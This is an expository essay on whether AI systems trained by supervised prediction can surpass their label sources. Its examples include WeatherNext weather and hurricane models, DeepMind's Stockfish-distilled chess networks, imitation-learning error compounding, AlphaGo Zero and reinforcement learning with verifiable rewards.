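Each training label is an analysis of the weather at a later time, the best available reconstruction of what happened. A physics model contributes to every analysis, but the label is not that model's forecast. The physics model's accuracy therefore need not limit the network's, as a human expert's skill can limit a network trained to imitate the expert.

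Suppose a physics model moves storms too slowly, so its five-day forecasts place them 200 kilometres behind their true positions. By the fifth day, satellites, ships and weather stations have recorded where the storms are, and the analysis places them there. A network trained on successive analyses therefore learns from examples in which storms move at nearly the right speed. If engineers had trained it on the physics model's five-day forecasts instead, it would have learned to move storms too slowly.

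WeatherNext 3 is partly trained to copy physics forecasts. The European Centre produces its operational analysis only every six hours, so Rasp and colleagues used physics forecasts made one to five hours ahead as labels for the hours in between. Errors in the physics model have little time to grow over such short periods. Everything else came from instruments, equations and records of past weather, and no stage involved rewards for results. Premise 2 therefore holds for these models, as it does for AlphaFold.

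Errors that the observations don't correct are more serious. In the formula above, the analysis keeps a share 1 − K of any error in the short forecast. If the physics model runs two degrees too warm in a mountain valley and K is 0.75, the analysis is still half a degree too warm. With no thermometer nearby, it is the full two degrees too warm. Like a mistake that all doctors share, this error does not average out. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) shows that even in the United States, which has many weather stations, both ERA5 and the European Centre's operational analysis are too warm in the south and too cold in the north.

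Rasp and colleagues state that models trained only on analyses inherit the analyses' biases, so they added labels closer to the original observations, including airport weather station readings, satellite-based rain estimates, and a database of past cyclones. To learn from the stations, they froze the main network and trained a small additional part to predict the readings. On stations kept out of training, its CRPS for temperature at short range was up to 40% lower than the physics ensemble's and up to 30% lower than the previous model's, WeatherNext 2. The station-trained part also beat WeatherNext 3's analysis-based predictions. Both used the same main network, so the labels probably account for much of the gain, but the station-trained part also received the exact elevation of each place.

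The rain forecasts repeat the pattern seen with skin lesions, where each network was best at predicting the kind of label it was trained on. WeatherNext 3 makes two rain forecasts, one trained on a widely used NASA product and the other on an estimate that Google derived from satellite radar. The NASA-trained forecast had lower errors when measured against the NASA product, the radar-trained forecast did better against ground radar in the United States, and the two were about equal against rain gauges. A model's measured improvement over other models also depends on the reference data. Compared with WeatherNext 2 and the physics ensemble, the radar-trained forecast reduced the error by up to 60% against the NASA product but only by up to 10% against the gauges.

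Analyses are still hard to replace where observations are sparse. The station-trained part of WeatherNext 3 had strong biases in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas when it was trained without them. Rasp and colleagues reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with readings taken from the analyses. WeatherNext 3 also needs an analysis to start each forecast, so it relies on a physics model every time it runs.

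The most serious bias that forecasting models inherit from their training data is in the strength of cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the DeepMind method behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 storms from 2025. FGN predicted the storms' positions better than the European Centre's physics ensemble in about 90% of cases. But its peak winds were too weak, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak winds stayed below 10%. FGN had learned from ERA5, which is known to underestimate cyclone winds. Its developers trained it further on newer analyses with stronger winds, but this evidently did not remove the weakness.

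### Two hurricane seasons

DeepMind's early models had the same problem, predicting the paths of cyclones well but their strength poorly, according to Lapointe (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*. Large air currents steer a storm, whereas small-scale processes near its centre largely determine how strong it gets. The developers built a version called WeatherNext Cyclones and also trained it on an expert database of past storms' positions, pressures and wind speeds. The National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025.

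After each season, the Hurricane Center checks its forecasts against its best reconstruction of every storm. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts for 2025 with the models' forecasts, using only occasions when every model compared had made one. The table gives average errors in the Atlantic, in nautical miles for a storm's position and in knots for its highest sustained wind.

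| | Position, 1 day | Position, 3 days | Position, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's cyclone model | 26 | 67 | 173 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Hurricane Center forecasters | 31 | 81 | 169 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| European global physics model | 38 | 103 | 175 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| US global physics model | 46 | 129 | 362 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
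| US regional hurricane model | 45 | 107 | 180 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |

At three days, DeepMind's position error was 18% below the human forecasters' and 35% below the European physics model's. The forecasters were slightly ahead at five days, but that comparison rests on only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's lead on position was larger at long range, with an error of 87 nautical miles at five days against the forecasters' 112. The forecasters predicted wind speed better there at every range. The model therefore surpassed experts with their tools at predicting storms' paths, but not their strength.

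However, the forecasters had DeepMind's model among their tools. The official forecasts may owe some of their accuracy to it, so the table does not compare the model with people working without it. Cangialosi and colleagues say that 2025 was the first season in which the Hurricane Center used AI models in its daily work. According to slides from NOAA, the US agency that runs the Hurricane Center, DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, were comparable to the official ones or slightly better. Lapointe credits the model with helping the forecasters predict Melissa's rapid strengthening.

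Forecasters also try not to move the predicted track back and forth every six hours, because evacuations are expensive, and this can make their forecasts less accurate. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), a newsletter article, gives Hurricane Lowell as an example. As the storm approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had by far the smallest position errors, but its early forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones.

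Only preliminary figures are available so far for 2026. Lowry reports figures compiled by Franklin up to 6 September, which show DeepMind's position errors at five days as much as 30% below the official forecast's. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed. The best wind forecasts came from a program that combines several models and corrects for their past errors, which suggests that other models still contained information that DeepMind's lacked.

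Hurricane Isaias reached the Florida panhandle at Destin on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by the weather company HurriLab. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the most accurate. The European and US physics ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. One storm proves little about average accuracy, and physics models will also forecast some storms well, but the result agrees with the figures for both seasons.

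The European Centre also has an AI model, which in 2025 predicted storm tracks better than the Centre's physics model but predicted winds worse than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction applied after the forecast, which cut the wind error to about a third of its earlier size in tests on the 2025 storms. A correction can do this only if the original forecast contained useful information about the storm's strength. The model had apparently learned to tell strong storms from weak ones but underestimated their winds, as one would expect if its training labels understated strong winds. This model and DeepMind's differ in design as well as in training data, so comparing them can't show how much DeepMind gained from the cyclone database.

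On storms from 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones' four-day forecasts were roughly as good as other leading models' three-day forecasts. DeepMind's researchers equate this gain of more than 24 hours with a decade of earlier progress. Grace suspected that chaos leaves little room for any system to predict the weather much further ahead than people already do. Chaos may still set a limit, but the physics models had not reached it for cyclones.

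### Records, and storms stronger than any in the data

A learned model might do well on familiar weather but fail when a heatwave or storm goes beyond its training data. There is less reason to expect this of a physics model, because its equations "have no special boundary at a historical record," as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues write in *Beyond the record* (2026). A widely cited study by Zhongwei Zhang and others, published earlier in 2026, seemed to confirm the worry. GraphCast and two other AI models did worse than the European Centre's physics model. They underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

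Later studies object to the method of that comparison. All three AI models produce a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and an average rarely reaches a record. Scoring only the days when a record was broken penalizes such forecasts further. Suppose a developing heatwave has a 90% chance of peaking at 35 degrees and a 10% chance of peaking at a record 41. The best forecast under squared error is 35.6, which misses by 5.4 degrees every time the record is broken. If only those occasions count, a forecaster who always predicts 41 gets a perfect score, despite nine false alarms for every success. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

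Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, scored single forecasts from 2022 in several ways. The physics model tended to do best when scored only on observed records, while the AI models generally did better under scores that also count false alarms. The AI models missed more records, and the physics model raised more false alarms. No score is neutral, since one that favoured the AI models can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) first converts each model's single forecasts into the best probabilities they can support. GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. This method measures the information a forecast could provide after correction, which is more than it provides as issued.

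Ensembles avoid most of these difficulties, because they can give a record a 10% chance without predicting it outright. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared two DeepMind ensembles with the European Centre's physics ensemble over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, including London's on 19 July, were above every forecast in the physics ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, one of the DeepMind ensembles, the share was 9% to 17%. Overall, about 48% more records occurred than the physics ensemble's forecasts implied, while the number implied by WeatherNext 2's forecasts was almost exactly right.

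A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, so many of the misses had occurred because its range of forecasts was too narrow. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error in the probability of a record was 24% lower than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's error was only 14% lower.

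Two features of the study made the test easier for WeatherNext 2. Wessel and colleagues counted anything above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but the model had trained on weather up to 2021 and may have seen some of these record values. They also checked the forecasts against the same kind of analysis that the model trains on, although checking against weather station readings gave similar results.

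Van Velthoven and colleagues dealt with the first point by counting only records more extreme than anything from 1979 to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles on forecasts two to ten days ahead and measured each record's margin against the normal variation at that place. The AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold in almost every case. As the margin increased, their lead grew for heat but shrank for wind. For all kinds of record, the lead shrank in longer-range forecasts.

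Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The two studies defined records differently and mainly used different analyses as the truth. In a separate test on forecasts from 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues showed that changing the analysis alone can reverse a ranking. Even so, both studies found that the AI ensembles were better on heat. Physics models are no longer better than the best AI systems at predicting record heat and cold, though both studies cover a single year.

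Forecasting a local record is also a mild test of whether a model can extrapolate beyond its training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, and global training data include many such days. A harder test is to remove a class of events from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones. The model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most powerful class, and the researchers concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms. The studies of heat and wind records do not overturn this result, because their models were trained on all the storms in the archive.

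DeepMind's researchers hope that larger ensembles will help. WeatherNext Cyclones can generate up to 1,000 possible futures for a storm, which makes rare outcomes more likely to appear among them. This works only if the model gives those outcomes some probability. If it has learned that storms never exceed a certain strength, generating more forecasts won't produce a stronger storm. Developers could add simulated storms stronger than any on record to the training data, but the answers would then come from a physics model, and the network would learn that model's mistakes about such storms.

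## Grandmaster-level chess learned from an engine's evaluations

The record of a chess game doesn't show which move would have been best. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind got that information from the chess engine Stockfish 16. They downloaded 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, discarded the players' moves and kept about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds rating each position and another 0.05 seconds rating each legal move in it. Rating the moves one after another would have taken about 24 years. The resulting public dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move ratings.

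Stockfish gives its ratings in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each rating c into a percentage chance of winning:

$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

A one-pawn advantage converts to a win probability of 59%, and a nine-pawn advantage, roughly a queen, to 96%. The researchers divided the probability scale into 128 equal bands and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the right band. The largest network had 270 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The networks played no games during training, and their predictions had no effect on the data, so this was supervised prediction. Memorised positions can't explain the results, since only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles in the main test start from a position in the training data.

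### Three things to predict

Ruoss and colleagues compared three kinds of label: the value of a move, the value of a position, and the move that Stockfish rated highest. Only the third is a move, so a short program has to turn the other predictions into play. With move values, it runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value Q̂. With position values, it runs the network on every position one move away, where the opponent is to play, and chooses the one with the lowest value V̂ for the opponent. With the third label, it plays the move with the highest predicted probability P̂. If s is the current position and s_a is the position after move a, the three rules are

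$$\arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a),\qquad \arg\min_a \hat V(s_a),\qquad \arg\max_a \hat P(a\mid s).$$

The first two rules evaluate about 30 moves per turn. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which also trained chess networks on Stockfish's labels, counts this as a search one move deep. None of the three rules searches any deeper.

The table compares small networks trained on a million games. Ratings are relative to the network that copied Stockfish's moves.

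| Label | Puzzles solved | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of a position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's chosen move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position supplies about 30 move values but only one position value, so training on move values provides many more labels. When all three networks trained on 40 million labels, move values lost their advantage over position values, while the network that copied Stockfish's moves remained about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the chosen move carries too little information, since it doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or would have lost a rook. The value networks' extra evaluations per turn may also have helped them, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

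It is not settled whether networks play better when trained to predict position values or to copy moves. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, the networks that predicted position values played worse. But the study also supports the idea that richer labels help, because a network that learned to predict future play as well as the next move beat one that only copied moves by 653 Elo points.

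The results depended on how often each position appeared in training and on the network's design, as well as on good labels. When common positions appeared in training as often as they do in real games, instead of once each, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83% to 50%. A convolutional network, an older design often used for images, solved only 17% after training on the same labels, though the team had not tuned it carefully.

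### How well the networks play

Ruoss and colleagues played their networks against other programs. In the table, AlphaZero is an earlier DeepMind program that, like Leela, learned by playing itself, and Stockfish is the version that produced the labels.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
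| DeepMind network, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| DeepMind network, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the strongest human players at roughly 3000, though the number depends on the rating system. Against bots, the same network reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish those games, and the ratings of people and bots may not be comparable because the two groups rarely play each other. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes that people miss. Chess masters who studied the network's games traced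 most of its losses against bots to a single blunder in each game.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings run well above ratings from in-person games, and no such network has played at the slow time controls used in classical tournaments. The only game record they found outside online blitz was a Leela network's 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports. The ranking of the three DeepMind networks is also unstable. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated them against Stockfish, they reached 2403, 2584 and 2505 in order of size, with the middle-sized network rated highest.

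The largest network therefore outplays almost everyone at fast online chess, but nobody has shown that it beats the best players. Premise 1 holds for it only in a weak sense of "surpass". The engine's labels may also contribute less than a comparison with ChessFormer suggests. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 to predict human moves, and it was rated about 2230 or higher in the same tests. Unlike ChessFormer, Maia-3 learned from players at all levels and receives their ratings as part of its input.

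Some of the network's weaknesses come from its labels and inputs. Its input is the current position without the earlier moves, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which ends the game in a draw. Every forced checkmate has the same label, 100%, whether it takes two moves or twenty. In a completely winning position, the network may therefore switch between plans and never finish. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program check with Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The play was therefore not entirely free of search, although Stockfish helped only in games that were already almost won.

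The smallest network also did much worse at Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Its rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539, which means that much of its skill depended on familiar kinds of positions.

Monroe and colleagues have since built a stronger network, which has the same name as Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer but little else in common with it. It treats each square of the board as a separate input and adjusts how the squares influence one another based on the position. It has 191 million parameters and uses about a third as much computation per move as DeepMind's largest network. It was rated 2466 in a tournament where the rating of DeepMind's network was fixed at 2299. Its training labels came from games that Leela had played against itself.

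### Where Stockfish's ratings came from

The first network that Stockfish used to evaluate positions learned from an earlier version of the engine, which was based on human chess heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues describe Stockfish's network this way, but the developers had changed the training data well before Stockfish 16, according to their records.

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand and tuned with test games. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* announced a network trained on millions of positions, each evaluated by a search of moderate depth. On 14 June 2021, the developers switched to a network trained on data from Leela. A copy of their notes, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), says that these data came from Leela's games against itself, and Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) confirms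 the source. Soon afterwards, Stockfish 14 used a network trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish.

The announcement of Stockfish 16 mentions "ongoing utilization of Leela's data". According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651* (2023), the developers trained its new network from scratch on data from two Leela runs, then retrained it three times on larger collections. They added more Leela data in September 2023 (Next Chess Move, *Update default net to nn-1ee1aba5ed4c.nnue*), and Ruoss and colleagues used a version of Stockfish from that December. Stockfish's dependence on Leela has grown since then. The developers trained Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and for Stockfish 19 they used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

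Premise 2 is therefore false for DeepMind's chess networks. Leela improved by playing games and learning from the results, Stockfish's network was trained on Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish supplied every label in ChessBench.

The networks may still not have needed reinforcement learning to reach their level of play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with search and a hand-built evaluation, so a Stockfish from before 2020 could probably have supplied labels good enough to train a strong player. But Stockfish's developers had tuned even its older, hand-built evaluation by playing test games. Monroe and colleagues report that the project tests over 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. This resembles reinforcement learning, except that people propose the changes and keep those that do well in games. Every version of Stockfish also searches for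 moves that lead to a win. Replacing the Leela data would therefore remove one source of outcome-directed optimisation from the labels, but the test games and the search would remain.

### One training step and the whole pipeline

A training step is free of outcome-directed optimisation if the model only learns to match labels in a fixed dataset. A pipeline, meaning everything that went into building the system, is free of it only if whatever produced the labels and any earlier model that training started from were also built without it. DeepMind's chess networks meet the first condition but not the second.

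| System | What it learns to match | Do its own games supply the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | Moves preferred by its search, and the results of its games | Yes |
| Stockfish 16's evaluation network | Mainly Leela data | No |
| DeepMind's chess networks | Stockfish's ratings | No |

Viewed alone, each update to Leela's network can look like supervised learning, because it trains the network to match recorded labels, which are the moves its search preferred and the result of the game. The overall process is reinforcement learning because the improved network then plays the next batch of games. Monroe and colleagues instead trained their network on a fixed collection of games from a Leela run of April 2024, keeping only those played after its strength had levelled off. They correctly call this supervised learning, but almost all of the trial and error had already taken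 place during Leela's training.

The same distinction applies to language models. Suppose a company trains one model by rewarding it whenever an automatic check finds its answer to a maths problem correct. The company then saves the model's worked solutions and trains a second model to predict them word by word. The second model never receives a reward, but the solutions it learns from may show habits, such as checking a result before giving it, that became common only because they were rewarded. If the company saves only the correct solutions, outcomes also determine which solutions the second model learns from.

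The second model's success would show that a model can acquire such an ability without rewards once another model has it, but not that predicting human writing leads to the same ability. A fairer test would train three copies of one model, the first on solutions written by people, the second on solutions the teacher wrote before its reward training, and the third on solutions it wrote afterwards. Any advantage of the third copy over the second would measure what the rewards contributed through the labels. Even a base model, trained only to predict text, could fail the pipeline test if the web pages it was trained on include answers from models trained with rewards.

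### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or program is called distillation. In DeepMind's tournament, the largest student model finished 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it should score about 9% against it. Ruoss and colleagues consider such a student "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", their term for the program that supplies the labels.

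Better labels didn't close the gap. In tests with a small network, giving Stockfish ten times as long to rate each move barely changed the share of puzzles the network solved, which was 83.3% with the longer time and 84.0% with the shorter. The network was apparently limited by its own size, design or training, not by the quality of Stockfish's ratings. There is no sign that it surpassed Stockfish, although a student could in principle do better than a teacher whose mistakes are random, as with the doctors' estimates. In one game, the network strongly preferred a move that Stockfish rejected, and the masters who analysed the position agreed with Stockfish.

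A distilled network is also weaker than the original when both can search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compressed a network trained by self-play into a much smaller student. With 100,000 searches per move, the original reached 3251 on that project's scale and the student reached 2873. The original reached only 1658 without search, so search added far more strength than compression removed.

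Miłosz and colleagues point out that copying a search can teach a network moves that may be poor choices without one, such as a move that works only if the player calculates the next ten moves correctly. The recorded games also come from strong players with search, and a network playing alone reaches different positions. The researchers therefore trained Monroe and colleagues' network through self-play for 2,000 steps, rewarding it for winning. The best version gained about 17 points, but they warn that this figure is probably inflated because they picked that version from many attempts. The experiment was too short to show what longer training would do.

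A network trained on an engine's evaluations can surpass that engine when combined with search. Stockfish's first neural network learned from the results of searches that used the old handwritten formula. The developers then replaced the formula with the network and tested the new version against the old one. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. This makes sense because each label already contained the result of looking ahead. If a network could perfectly predict the result of an eight-move search, an eight-move search using that network would be as good as a sixteen-move search using the old formula. Leela's training repeats this process many times, with each improved network guiding the search that produces the next labels.

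### What distillation means for safety

Ruoss and colleagues argue that this kind of training has little potential to introduce unknown abilities rapidly, because a strong program must already exist to supply the labels. That is reasonable for a student used alone, but the first Stockfish network shows that a student combined with search can surpass its teacher. The limit on what a student can do therefore depends on how people use it as well as how they trained it.

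The student has practical advantages. DeepMind's largest network needed about 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds with the settings that produced the labels. Developers can also inspect a fixed dataset and remove unwanted examples before training. But a network may still look ahead without a search program. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks learned to represent good future moves internally, even though it chooses its move in a single pass.

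The main difficulty for the optimism in premise 5 is that someone has to build the teacher first. If the worry is about systems that search for whatever raises their score, developers face that risk while building and running the teacher, before any student exists. In chess, this is harmless because the teacher acts only on a board and the rules define winning exactly. No comparable program exists for running a company or a research laboratory. To produce labels for such work, developers might first have to build a system that tries actions and learns from the results, which is what proponents of premise 5 hope to avoid.

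## What learning from consequences adds

For most long tasks, no program can supply the answers, so the record contains only what people did. A system that acts and learns from the results can try things nobody in the record tried, find out which early step led to a later success, and practise recovering from its own mistakes. Premise 5 depends on how far supervised prediction can go without these advantages.

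### How copying errors compound

Suppose a model learns to drive by copying a careful driver. The driver never drifts onto the verge, so the data contain no examples of steering back from it. If the model drifts slightly, it faces a scene unlike anything in its training data, which makes a second mistake more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the model makes a mistake in a situation the expert would get into, and let T be the number of steps in the task. Each step costs between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, π* the expert and π̂ the copy, then

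$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

Because T is squared, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra cost. The table compares two models that each make a mistake 1% of the time while on the expert's path. One returns to the path immediately after a mistake, and the other never returns, so every later step is also wrong.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
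|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

Real systems fall between the last two columns. A language model is trained on many passages in which people notice an error and go back, so it has some examples of recovery to copy. But those examples show recovery from human mistakes, and a model's mistakes may be different.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). They let the model act, asked the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, added the answers to the dataset and retrained the model, then repeated the process. In a racing game, a model trained only on an expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. A model trained with the new method stopped falling off the track after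 15 rounds.

So a model can learn to recover from its mistakes without rewards. But this is no longer training on a fixed record, because the model's driving determines which situations enter the dataset. The method also needs an expert who is available throughout training and knows the right action. Weather models don't need an expert when they train on their own forecasts, because the recorded weather is the right answer whatever the model predicted. But no archive contains the right action for a situation that only the model's own mistakes produce, and if the task is beyond every expert, nobody can supply it either.

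### Credit for early steps, and results nobody recorded

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adjusts a model's internal numbers θ in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,(R-b),$$

where a_t is the action the model took in situation s_t, R is the final result and b is the average result. Everything the model did before a better-than-average result becomes more likely. Over many games, a rook sacrifice that pays off fifteen moves later turns up more often in wins, while the irrelevant moves average out. More refined methods also train a network to estimate the chance of winning from each position. If that estimate usually rises from 40% to 70% after the sacrifice, the program can credit the move without waiting for the end of the game.

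A model can learn part of this from a fixed record of old games, such as how often each kind of position led to a win. But if no player in the record ever made the sacrifice, the record has no result for it. The model may guess correctly by generalising from similar moves, though someone has to play the move to find out whether the guess is right.

Learning from consequences takes a lot of computation for little information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates both amounts for OpenAI's o3 on a set of software tasks from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. At a task length where o3 succeeded half the time, a single attempt might take about a million generated tokens. A pass-or-fail result at even odds carries at most one bit of information, so training on such tasks would give the model less than one bit per million tokens. Supervised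 prediction compares the model's prediction with a label at every token.

### One Go network, trained in two ways

The cleanest comparison of the two kinds of training comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind's Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started from random play and knew only the rules. For each move, it searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network. The researchers then trained the network to match the moves the search preferred, π, and the eventual result, z, by minimising

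$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large internal numbers. Here v is the network's prediction of the result and p_a its probability for move a. The improved network guided the search in the next batch of games.

They also trained a second network of the same design on an archive of games between strong human players. Both networks played with the same kind of search and the same thinking time. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, by about five percentage points. The self-play network was better at predicting which professional would win, although it had never seen a human game. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

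In Go, then, a network can get worse at matching human moves while getting better at playing. This is strong evidence against relying on human games alone. But besides adding a reward, the experiment used self-play to produce far more games than the human archive held, and the network learned from moves chosen by a search. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the results of games, the search and the quantity of data each contributed to the advantage. It also doesn't show that every strong network must play its own games, since another network can acquire the finished skill through distillation.

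AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that it first outperformed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. Board games suit this method unusually well because the rules supply a perfect simulator and losing a million games wastes only electricity. A company that wanted to learn management by trial and error would have no such simulator, and its mistakes would do real damage.

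### Asking for a good result

Some methods use outcomes without letting the model act during training. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a fixed file of recorded behaviour and labels each step with the total reward that followed it,

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

The network learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the total reward that followed. In use, it is given a high total and predicts what someone who achieved that total would have done. After training on random walks through a small set of connected points, it could produce short routes when given a high total. On several standard video games and simulated robot tasks, it did about as well as, or better than, the leading methods for reinforcement learning from fixed data.

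The training is supervised prediction because the dataset is fixed, with the outcome as an input and the action as the label. In principle, a chess model could learn this way from amateurs' wins and losses and then play as the winners did. However, much of the data in the Decision Transformer experiments came from agents that had learned from rewards, so the whole pipeline behind those results included reinforcement learning.

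The method also does not separate luck from skill. Suppose people choose between a guaranteed 50 points and a gamble that pays 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone who scored 100 took the gamble, so a model asked for 100 points will gamble too, and earn 10 points on average when it could have had 50. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) analysed this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck*. A chess model has a milder version of the problem, because some of the amateurs' wins followed bad moves that the opponent failed to punish. If the requested total is far above any in the file, the model has no reliable examples to copy.

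Language models that forecast real events are a different kind of boundary case. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues took questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and gave a model with 14 billion parameters news headlines about them. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability p. After the event, the training program rewarded it with a score based on

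$$-(p-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for something that happened scores −0.04, and a forecast of 30% scores −0.49. The trained model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a much larger system, and its stated probabilities were better calibrated.

An ordinary supervised loss could have trained the final number, because the event itself supplies the label. But the record has no label for the reasoning that should come before that number. So the program samples several lines of reasoning for the same question and makes those that ended in better forecasts more likely. This is outcome-directed reinforcement learning, but a very mild form of it, because the model's choices change only the text it writes for itself and have no effect on the event.

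These forecasters weaken premise 5 because they show that rewards can train something the recorded answers don't cover, even where outcomes are plentiful and nobody has to act to obtain them. They also support the premise, because a developer could apply such rewards to a system that only answers questions.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Companies now train language models on a large scale using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a solution when an automatic check finds its answer correct. RLVR raises scores a great deal, but it is less clear whether it teaches models to do anything they couldn't already do.

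Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after RLVR and gave each of them many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

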